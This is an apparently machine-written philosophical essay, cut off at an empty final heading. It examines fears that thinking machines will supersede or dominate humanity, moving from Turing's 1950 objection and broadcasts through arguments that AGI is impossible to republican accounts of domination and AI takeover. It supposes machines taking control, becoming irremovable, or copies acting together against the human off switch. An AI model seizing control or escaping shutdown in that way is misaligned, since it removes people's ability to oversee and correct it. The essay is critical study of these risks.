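# Fears that thinking machines will dominate or supersede humanity, and whether they are reasons not to build them

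## Turing's objection and the three fears in it

A thinking machine is a machine that can do the intellectual work humans do by thinking, whether or not it is conscious. Long before anyone could build one, people feared that it might end our claim to be the cleverest thing in creation, take our place, or rule over us. Some of them concluded that no such machine could exist, and others that nobody should make one. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), one of the founders of computer science, met both reactions when he began to argue in public that computers could think.

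Turing also wrote the best-known statement of the fear. It takes up a few lines of his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he attributed it to an imaginary opponent, mostly to make fun of it.

### The imitation game and the "heads in the sand"

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and the questions can be on any subject, including poetry, arithmetic and chess. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would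 have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right answer after five minutes of questioning.

The philosopher Jack Copeland stresses in his introduction to Turing's paper that the imitation game is a criterion for thinking and not a definition of it. A machine might think in a thoroughly unhuman way and lose the game for that reason.

Turing then addressed nine objections, the second of which he called "Heads in the Sand". It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. Turing remarked that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of us who think about the matter at all. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like proof that we must be, because then we could never lose our "commanding position". He suspected that this feeling explained the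 popularity of the theological objection, which holds that only beings with immortal souls can think. He also expected intellectuals to feel it most strongly, since they value thinking more than other people do and base more of their belief in human superiority on it.

Turing replies in two sentences. He says the argument is too thin to need refuting and that "consolation would be more appropriate", perhaps to be found in the transmigration of souls.

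The reply is logically fair, since an outcome can be dreadful and still happen. But Turing did not claim that the consequences would be good, or even tolerable. Someone can agree with him that machines could think and still dread the prospect, and consolation is little use to a person deciding whether to build them.

### The same fear in 1948

Turing had discussed similar objections two years earlier in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the National Physical Laboratory, the British government laboratory where he had been designing a computer. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, traces how the objections changed between the two texts. The first objection on the 1948 list is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have "any rivals in intellectual power". The second is a religious belief that any attempt to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after Prometheus,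 who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth. Turing called both "purely emotional" and said that they did not really need refuting. He added that argument would hardly prevail against them, though "the actual production of the machines would probably have some effect".

Gonçalves sees two separate questions here: whether intelligent machines could ever exist, and whether anyone should ever build them. That seems right, and it means that Turing faced the case against building from the start, in a religious form. In 1950 he answered it in religious terms. He wrote that the builder of a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children, since in both cases people merely provide "mansions for the souls that He creates". This is a neat answer to a charge of sacrilege, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who has no religious scruple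 and simply expects the machines to do harm.

In the 1948 report, Turing also made a concession that he left out of the later paper. He wrote that those who admit mankind could have intellectual rivals all agree that this would be very disagreeable. He compared it with another animal species superseding us, which he thought was indisputably possible in theory and almost as disagreeable.

### "Greatly humbled": the broadcasts of 1951

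Turing said more about the consequences on the radio than he ever did in print. Turing (1951), in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May and repeated on 3 July, pointed out that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" Suppose that we kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even so, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He brought back the comparison with animals, this time choosing the pig and the rat. We have lived beside pigs and rats for so long, without their growing much cleverer, that we have stopped worrying about them. The danger from machines is closer. If it comes at all, he said, it will almost certainly come within the next millennium, which makes it "remote but not astronomically remote". (According to his mother, Turing did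 not listen to the first broadcast but plucked up the courage to hear the repeat.)

The off switch in this passage separates being in charge from being cleverer, which the 1950 paper had combined in the phrase "commanding position". Humans might stay in charge by cutting the machines' power, but the machines would still be cleverer.

Turing (1951) went further in the other talk of that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. He asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were a genuine possibility and to consider the consequences of building them. He foresaw great opposition, some of it religious and some from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He argued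 that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

Immortality and conversation might well make the machines cleverer than us, and the talk gives some reason to expect this. But it gives no reason why they should want control, and it doesn't mention the switch that Turing had relied on in the other broadcast. A listener could accept every step before the "therefore" without accepting the conclusion.

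### Butler's war on the machines

Turing referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* for an account of how the machines would take control. He had been fond of the book since his late teens, and his mother thought it may have set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine.

Butler (1835–1902) was an English writer who spent five years of his youth in New Zealand, where he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines" under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated the rapid improvement of machinery as a kind of evolution. He asked what was likely to succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that it would be the machines. He wrote that they were gaining ground on us every day and that the outcome was only a question of time.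 He concluded, in a passage quoted in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them" and that everyone who wished the human species well should destroy every machine of every sort.

In *Erewhon*, published anonymously in 1872, Butler imagined a country that had followed this advice. Its people have destroyed their machines and, according to Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity*, banned advanced machinery before it could overtake them. The novel explains the ban in a long section called "The Book of the Machines", which reworks the letter of 1863. The section starts from a puzzle about Darwin. If life arose from dead matter, living things may be only very intricate mechanisms, and if so, Butler saw no reason why machines could not one day become intricate enough for us to call them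 living.

The proposal to destroy the machines before they displace us came from a satirist, Butler, some eighty years before the electronic computer. Gonçalves reads the whole conceit as a satire on Darwin's theory, so it is hard to know how much of the alarm Butler felt himself. Some later readers took the alarm at face value. In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that he did not see why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". A few days later Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey, wrote to the newspaper urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He warned that even materialists would feel obliged to guard themselves, like Butler's Erewhonians, against machines that might turn out hostile.

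### How serious was Turing?

In the same interview, Turing said that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. The *British Medical Journal* wrote that he probably did not mean this "to be taken too seriously", and scholars have disagreed about his tone ever since.

In his 2004 edition of Turing's writings, Copeland called the vision of machines that outstrip us and take control hackneyed, and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, writing about the broadcasts in 2015, heard "gentle mockery" in them of people who panic about machines out of control. She granted that the humour had a serious edge, and that Turing seemed almost to welcome the humiliating lesson for the human race.

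Gonçalves finds neither reading adequate. He takes the broadcasts as satire aimed at intellectuals in positions of power. His best evidence is a lecture that Turing gave to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. Turing said that the people who worked with the new computer would divide into "masters", who plan its instructions, and "servants", who feed it with cards, and that in time the machine would take over both jobs. The masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish", which Turing called "a very real danger". According to Gonçalves, Turing hoped that private individuals, rather than states or large companies, would bring up learning machines like children, and he thought such machines would help spread power more evenly.

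The comic-strip reading is the weakest of the three. Turing put forward some version of the argument every year from 1947 to 1951, to mathematicians, his employers, philosophers and the general public, which suggests that he was not merely joking. People who knew him saw no conflict between the humour and the purpose. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend, recalled him reading passages of the 1950 paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle", and in the same recollection described the paper as propaganda for the view that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour. Denis Williams, who knew him at King's College, Cambridge, said that jest and earnestness were often closely mixed in him.

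Gonçalves's positive claim is harder to accept in full. Turing does criticize the masters in his 1947 lecture, but his May 1951 broadcast is about what we should feel "as a species", and his 1948 report says that the unwillingness to admit a rival is as common among other people as among intellectuals, who merely have more to lose. The hope for a fairer spread of power is also mostly a reconstruction, and it relies heavily on a remembered quip about proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning. It is also hard to see how power would spread among ordinary people if the machines had taken control. Proudfoot's middle position, mockery with an edge, fits the texts about as well as any other reading. Even if Turing was teasing his listeners, his prediction that machines would take control could still be true.

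### Superiority, supplanting, domination

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the philosophers Graham Oppy and David Dowe distinguish three fears behind the objection. The first is that thinking machines would take away our best grounds for believing ourselves superior to everything else in the universe, because we would no longer be the only ones able to reason. The second is that we would be "supplanted", since machines that could think much better than we can would very likely follow. The third is that we would be "dominated", because the machines might take over the universe and enslave or exterminate us.

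All three fears already appear in Turing's work. The humbled species of the first broadcast has lost its superiority. The pig and the rat, like the intellectuals afraid for their jobs, are examples of the fear of being supplanted. "Take control" refers to domination, or at least a way to it. (Philosophers often use "domination" more exactly, for subjection to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses that power.) The fears overlap somewhat, since a species that machines had exterminated would also have lost its place to them.

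Separating the fears is useful because each depends on different conditions. A single machine that reasons as well as we do would end the human monopoly on reason, even if it stayed in a laboratory and followed instructions. For machines to supplant us, they must be better than we are, or at least as good and cheaper, and people must let them take the roles humans now fill. Domination requires machines that act on the world in ways their makers cannot stop. Oppy and Dowe give no argument that this would happen, and asking "Who's to say" only moves the burden of proof onto whoever is not afraid.

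They say the objection expresses fears and is not an argument that machines cannot think, though someone who took the fears seriously might find in them reasons to give up building such machines. They call determining whether there are good reasons to take the fears seriously "a major task" and do not attempt it.

The three fears involve different levels of machine capability, which two modern terms help distinguish. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. AGI would be enough to trouble our sense of superiority and threaten many people's work. Turing was describing something closer to superintelligence when he spoke of machines that outstrip our feeble powers and take control.

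When OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was the latest excitement, Oppy and Dowe judged that it was not close to passing Turing's test. Gonçalves argued in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) that transformers, the family of models that includes GPT-3, can pass it, although they learn far less efficiently than the child-like machines Turing had in mind. As of autumn 2026, the leading systems are much more capable than those in either account, and the dispute is now over whether any of them counts as AGI.

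## Denying that machines can think and arguing against building them

Turing's imaginary opponent goes straight from dread to disbelief. Written out, the reasoning is short:

1. If machines could think, the consequences would be dreadful.
2. Therefore machines cannot think.

Even if thinking machines would be dreadful, it does not follow that machines cannot think, because dreadful things happen. The same reasoning would imply that no large asteroid will ever hit the Earth and that no biopsy will ever find cancer. The inference would be valid with the added premise that nothing dreadful is ever true, but nobody believes that. Inferring that a claim is false because its truth would be bad, or true because its truth would be good, is called an argument from consequences.

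A variant of this argument objects to the effects of believing that machines can think, whether or not they can. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, attacked the idea of thinking machines in a June 1949 lecture. According to Gonçalves, he complained that the idea "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and erodes religious beliefs that support good conduct. He may have been right, but a belief can have bad effects and still be true. His complaint is at most a reason for Turing to have kept his views to himself.

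The same dread can support a valid argument if the conclusion is about what to do:

1. People can build thinking machines.
2. If people build them, the consequences will be dreadful.
3. People ought not to do things that will have dreadful consequences.
4. Therefore people ought not to build thinking machines.

The conclusion of the argument against building thinking machines follows from its premises, though one can still reject a premise, for instance because large enough benefits might outweigh the harm. The fear is relevant to this argument because the terribleness of an outcome is an excellent reason not to bring it about, even though it is not evidence about whether the outcome is possible.

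This practical argument assumes that people can build the machines. If they can't, the dreadful consequences will never arrive, and a ban would forbid something impossible. So someone who concludes that machines cannot think, as Turing's opponent does, cannot also use this argument against building them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that the fears might lead someone to give up the project if that person is already persuaded that it can succeed.

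### Who holds which position

Whether thinking machines are possible and whether people should build them are separate questions, so there are four possible positions. Turing thought thinking machines were possible and saw no impiety in making them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought computers might well be able to do the work of judges and psychiatrists but should not do it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible and regard talk of machines destroying mankind as hyperbole. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved formally that building human-level cognition is intractable, and they think the attempt is damaging cognitive science.

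| | Permissible to build, or to try | Not permissible |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible** | Turing | Weizenbaum, for machines that replace human judgment; Butler's Erewhonians, in fiction |
| **Impossible** | Landgrebe and Smith | van Rooij and colleagues |

Some of these people fit their categories only loosely. Weizenbaum objected mainly to handing certain tasks to computers, and only sometimes to the research itself. Landgrebe and Smith have not explicitly said that trying to build AGI is acceptable, but they see no danger in its arrival and approve of narrower AI that people supervise carefully.

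### Weizenbaum's "ought not"

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Many users took it more seriously than he thought they should, and his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) drew partly on that experience. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even arrive at correct ones, but argues that "they ought not be given such tasks."

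Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of Weizenbaum's book, explains his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation that can be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotion. Weizenbaum thought that computers would always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom, so they should never make important decisions.

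Weizenbaum allowed that a machine could produce a verdict but denied that it could ever be wise. His argument that machines ought not to be judges relies on that denial. A defender might say instead that people are entitled to be judged by a fellow human, however wise machines become, but that position needs its own argument for why the judge's humanity matters so much.

Weizenbaum also proposed two tests for identifying research that scientists should refuse to do. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, quotes both and finds them weak. The first rules out work that every civilized person ought to find disgusting even to contemplate, such as coupling an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second rules out work with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", and his example was automatic speech recognition. That example is less convincing now that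 millions of people dictate messages to their phones, and the test is so broad that it would have ruled out the printing press. Still, it has the form of the practical argument, because worrying about the side effects of speech recognition assumes that speech recognition is possible.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* in 2022. Their argument that AGI is impossible does not depend on whether its consequences would be bad. Rapaport (2023) sets out the argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* as follows. The human brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer intelligence like ours is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and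 no such model of a complex system is possible. AGI is therefore impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts depend on one another, it exchanges energy with its surroundings, its behaviour changes with context, and it has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast this with a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations.

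The mathematical core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, when following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, so she loses about 5 per cent a round. Over many rounds, almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero even though the average across players grows.

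A machine learning system adjusts itself until it makes few errors on a sample of past data, and its makers use that error rate to estimate the error rate in use. The estimate is reliable only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. According to Landgrebe and Smith, human behaviour never satisfies this condition. A conversation, for instance, keeps creating new contexts and changing what the speakers intend. Even excellent performance on past data therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on new cases.

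An obvious objection is that brains are physical and computers can simulate physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and if he is right, it can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that nobody could supply the starting data anyway, which would include the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but claim that we can never get the model needed to simulate it.

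Rapaport's reply seems to me the right one, or at least the most damaging. He distinguishes between saying that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems and saying that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, stronger claim but mostly give evidence for the first. They compare their result with the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, but they offer no such proof. They cite the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg for the claim that no future mathematics will help.

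Rapaport also asks why anyone would need a perfect emulation. Humans drive imperfectly and sometimes miss a pun, and they manage in a complex world with very incomplete models of it. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, concede that machines can emulate the mind in part, as a forecast emulates the weather. But weather forecasts are useful, and a machine that emulated the mind about as well might do most human intellectual work, which is all a thinking machine has to do. The lack of a guarantee that a machine will handle the next case is also a weak basis for predicting that it will fail, since people have no such guarantee either.

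### Van Rooij and the intractability proof

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors rely on computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is intractable if the work grows so fast that no computer could solve large instances. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation but deny that anyone could feasibly produce it in a machine, and they conclude that any system built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

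Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, explains and disputes the proof that machine learning cannot produce "AGI". In the proof, an engineer has a supply of examples, each pairing a situation with what a human did in it. She must find a program, below some fixed length, that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. A fast method for her task would also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. That problem is deciding, from a source of examples, whether some short program predicts them perfectly or none does appreciably better than guessing, given a promise that one of the two is true. The proof's conclusion is that, since no fast method exists for the known problem, none exists for the engineer's.

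Guerzhoy argues that the proof allows too wide a range of examples. It works only if the engineer's method must succeed on almost any source of examples, including ones that resemble the output of a cipher. Human behaviour is far more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. The proof does restrict the examples to those that a computer could generate quickly, but these still include an enormous amount that no human would ever do. The proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

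Guerzhoy's best point is that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that programs have classified successfully since 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that such behaviour is hard to learn, even for systems with a built-in aptitude for the material, as some networks have for images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI impossible in this way, not that AGI is possible.

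### What recent AI results show

The AI results of 2025 and 2026 are stronger evidence against some premises of these arguments than against their conclusions. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI requires programs to emulate human behaviour in dialogues, and that programs cannot do so because this behaviour cannot be modelled mathematically. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. In 2023 Rapaport suggested that ChatGPT arguably gave replies appropriate to a conversation as a whole, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. The claim that programs cannot emulate dialogue is therefore either false or true only of perfect emulation, which AGI probably doesn't require.

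In a 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith respond to the newer results by attacking the tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading systems scored near 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which strongly suggests the solutions were in their training data. When a harder set with non-public code came out, leading models scored only about 23 per cent on it.

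These criticisms of the benchmark are fair, but the flaws have opposite effects on scores. Leaked solutions make a model look better than it is, while some of the flawed tests make it look worse by rejecting code that worked. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training material. Solving 23 per cent of the problems in unfamiliar private code counts against that prediction, though it fits a milder claim that machines do worse with what is new.

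Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that poor benchmark results do not prove their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI. Failures up to 2026 cannot establish what all later machines will be unable to do, and successes short of AGI do not refute the thesis either. Some philosophers and scientists think AGI has already been achieved. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on an article which concludes that the machines Turing envisioned "have finally arrived" and answers the objections that language models merely parrot text, lack agency or make things up. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that such systems still fail in open-ended environments. Much of this dispute is about how much a machine must be able to do to count as generally intelligent.

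Evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' view is harder to specify, because if every system of the near future is a decoy, an impressive performance shows only that the system is a good decoy. Calling these systems decoys may not reassure people who worry about their jobs or about machines taking control.

### Suspect motives

Turing may well have been right that vanity made the theological objection popular, but that doesn't show that the objection is wrong. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

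Turing feared a cruder version of this mistake. Early in 1952, when he was facing prosecution for a relationship with a man, he wrote to a friend that some people might in future use this syllogism: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think." A fact about Turing has no bearing on what machines can do. Similarly, neither a wish to live without fear nor an AI company's wish to sell its products has any bearing on whether complex systems are ergodic.

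Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something, so a reader who cannot follow a proof can reasonably ask what the people offering it stand to gain. But that is a reason to get the proof checked. Guerzhoy looked for the premise that failed in van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, without asking why they wanted it.

### Whether stakes can bear on belief

Turing's opponent was wrong to treat dread as evidence, but the stakes could still affect what one may believe. The philosophers Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath and Jason Stanley have defended a view called pragmatic encroachment, according to which the worse the consequences of being wrong, the more evidence a person needs before she may believe something or claim to know it.

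In the usual example, a woman sees a long queue at a bank on Friday afternoon and thinks of coming back the next day. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, she can reasonably assume the bank will be open and go home. If she will lose her house unless she pays in a cheque before Monday, she should go in and ask, even though her memory is equally good in both cases.

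If people act on the belief that machines could never think, or could never do much harm, and that belief is false, the results might be catastrophic. So the belief needs unusually strong evidence, and the more dreadful the danger, the stronger the evidence must be. The dread felt by Turing's opponent is therefore a reason to be slower to conclude that there is nothing to worry about, which is the opposite of what he wanted.

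Many philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment. They hold that evidence alone determines what one knows and that stakes affect only what one should do. But they too would tell the woman to go in and ask.

If stopping AI research would lead to deaths that the research could have prevented, then people who want to stop it because they are convinced it will end in disaster also need strong evidence. When the stakes are high on both sides, a careful person may have no settled belief and will have to act on probabilities.

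### The sceptic's arithmetic

It can make sense to oppose an attempt to do something impossible, because a failed attempt can still waste money or produce something harmful. The alchemists never turned lead into gold, but some of them presumably poisoned themselves with mercury while trying. Van Rooij's objections are of this kind. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* reports that she called the pursuit of AGI a fool's errand and a waste of resources, and her paper argues that the decoys give us an impoverished picture of our own minds.

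Rapaport jokes in passing that a machine that failed to understand a pun "might still 'rule the world'". If he is right, the impossibility of AGI would not by itself show that machines will never dominate us, despite the title of Landgrebe and Smith's book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

Most sceptics should not be completely certain that thinking machines are impossible. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that they are, but thinks that if they are possible, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will lead to disaster. Her overall probability of disaster is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. If the disaster killed everyone alive, some eight billion people, the expected loss would be about 40 million lives.

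Greater certainty lowers the risk, but not very quickly. If she is 99 per cent sure that thinking machines are impossible, the risk is one in 1,000. To reduce it to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999 per cent sure. The existing arguments seem unlikely to justify that much certainty. Suppose an argument has four independent premises and she is 95 per cent confident of each. The chance that all four are true is about 81 per cent (0.95<sup>4</sup>), so she would need other grounds to be even 95 per cent sure of the conclusion.

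The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the 10 per cent already allows for the chance that nobody builds the machines. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can also make any fantasy frightening, which is a good objection when somebody has made up a probability of one in a trillion to win the argument. But one in 200 is a more ordinary risk, and it came from the sceptic's own estimates. It makes "I think it's impossible" a poor reason to ignore the danger, though it doesn't show that anyone should ban AI research, which might have large benefits.

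### Wishful safety and vivid danger

The argument from consequences can also run in the other direction. Someone who wants the cures and wealth that thinking machines could bring may conclude that the machines will be safe. This reasoning is no better than that of Turing's opponent, since it infers that the machines are safe because the consequences would be wonderful if they were. The benefits may be a reason to try to make the machines safe, or to accept some risk, but they are not evidence of how the machines will behave.

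Pessimists are prone to a different mistake, believing that thinking machines are near because the danger is easy to picture. Psychologists have long known that people judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. A film about killer robots makes the danger easier to picture, but it doesn't mean such robots will be built any sooner.

It is hard to tell how often people reason in these ways. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests gave in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that 82 per cent of the pairs had contradictory conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and causal claims. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy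 both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI systems as spam filters block junk mail, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Landgrebe and Smith make the same comparison for AGI.

On this evidence, neither side openly argues from its hopes or fears. But Koçak and colleagues studied public statements, which may not reveal why people hold their views. Few people would admit on a podcast that they think AI is safe because they want it to be. People's stated premises are still the ones to examine, because evidence can count for or against a claim such as that an assistant will stop a manipulative machine.

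## What domination by machines would be and why it would be bad

The case against building thinking machines needs the premise that the consequences would be dreadful, and of the three fears, domination seems the easiest to fit to that premise. Oppy and Dowe's examples of domination were enslavement and extermination. These differ, since no one rules an exterminated species. Much of the recent philosophy instead concerns machines that would rule us but treat us well.

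### Pettit and the kind master

In the 1990s the political philosopher Philip Pettit revived the republican idea of freedom, which comes from the political thought of the Roman republic and its heirs. He was arguing against the "negative" idea of liberty that Isaiah Berlin had made famous, on which people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The standard counterexample is a slave whose kind master never gives him an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but it would be odd to call him free, because the master can start giving orders whenever he likes. In a passage quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), Pettit makes the point with doors. Open doors are not enough for freedom, he argues, if a "doorkeeper" could close them at little cost to himself.

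The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this idea to machines in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He takes his definition from Pettit, for whom one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax office interferes with nearly everyone, but it doesn't dominate taxpayers who can contest its decisions and vote out the government behind it.

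The definition seems to count too many relationships as domination. A very strong man could overpower most of his neighbours, however gentle he is, and the students in a lecture room could together throw out the professor. Simpson (2017) argues for a related reason that freedom as Pettit defines it is impossible. Citizens escape domination by their government only if they are strong enough together to resist it, but then they are also strong enough to dominate any individual citizen.

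Republicans answer that the bare possibility of people ganging up is not enough for domination. The strong man would have to reckon with the police, and no student has reason to think that the others will follow if she charges the lectern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), the political theorist Frank Lovett counts a group as dominating someone only if its members are already poised to act together, like the diners and staff of an expensive restaurant when a homeless man comes in to use the toilet. This only partly solves Simpson's problem, since a public poised to resist its government may also be poised to turn on an unpopular individual. The republican answer is still reasonable for ordinary neighbours and students, but it would be a poor one for very capable machines, because the police cannot deter a system they cannot stop, and a thousand copies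 of one program might have little trouble acting together.

### What domination is not

A chess program can beat every grandmaster without gaining any power over us. A machine that changes someone's mind with good arguments only influences her, though Pettit counts misleading people about their options as interference. A driverless car with faulty brakes can do terrible harm, as a storm can, but neither has power over anyone in the relevant sense. The kind master, by contrast, dominates without doing any other harm. Killing someone ends her domination, although the power to kill her at will is about as complete as domination gets.

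Disempowerment is a broader idea. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the ability to do a wide range of things oneself. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent to it and it serves their interests. Bales calls power-over domination when it is illegitimate. He calls it incapacitation when people lose the power to make decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

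These losses can occur separately. Machines that took all the farmland would incapacitate us even if they never gave us orders. A human tyrant with total power would dominate everyone else, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still decide where civilisation went. Domination can be temporary, since masters sometimes free their slaves, but a takeover is permanent by definition, because it means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

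### Who dominates whom

In his 1863 letter, before calling for war on the machines, Butler suggested that people might be quite comfortable under them. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and the machines would treat us kindly because they would need us to maintain them. The machines would still dominate us, because their need for us would not by itself give us control. A farmer needs his horses too, but they cannot bargain with him. If people could credibly threaten to stop maintaining the machines, they would have some control, and the domination would be less complete.

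Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the same picture in 1970: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow replies that even a kind owner's pets have the run of the house only while the owner allows it, and they must work to please him. He adds that people in that position would find it hard to plan, because they would always be wondering how their superiors might react.

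An AI government that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be a harder case. Sparrow says that a government must be "hostage to reason", by which he means that it must listen to its citizens and justify itself in terms they accept, and that they must be able to overthrow it if it fails to convince them. A superintelligence that nobody could remove would dominate its citizens even if it always listened to them and never went against their wishes.

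Perhaps engineers could build the machine so that it was unable to want to act against us. Sparrow doubts that they could, and he also doubts that such a machine would count as an agent. The second doubt is weak because, as Luck points out in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Pettit himself allows that an inner limit can reduce domination if it disables the powerful party, as a deep neurosis might. So a ruler that could not turn on its subjects might not dominate them. But if its makers could rewrite its limits whenever they liked, they would dominate everyone else.

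As long as Turing's power switch works and people can use it without serious harm to themselves, the machines dominate nobody, however much cleverer they are. People dominate the machines if the machines are agents with choices of their own, but not if they are mere tools, because only agents can be dominated. The switch gives less protection once the machines run the hospitals and the food supply, since turning them off would then kill people.

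Someone also has to control the switch. If a few people rule through obedient machines, those people dominate everyone else, using the machines as earlier rulers used muskets and prisons. Bales mentions this possibility in one sentence and sets it aside as a different subject from AI takeover, but it deserves more attention. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who can desert or stall, and machines that never disobeyed would remove that check. Obedience makes matters worse here, though it is desirable in the other cases. This kind of rule also requires neither superintelligence nor machines with their own goals, so it depends on fewer assumptions than rule by machines does.

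### Whether a master needs a will

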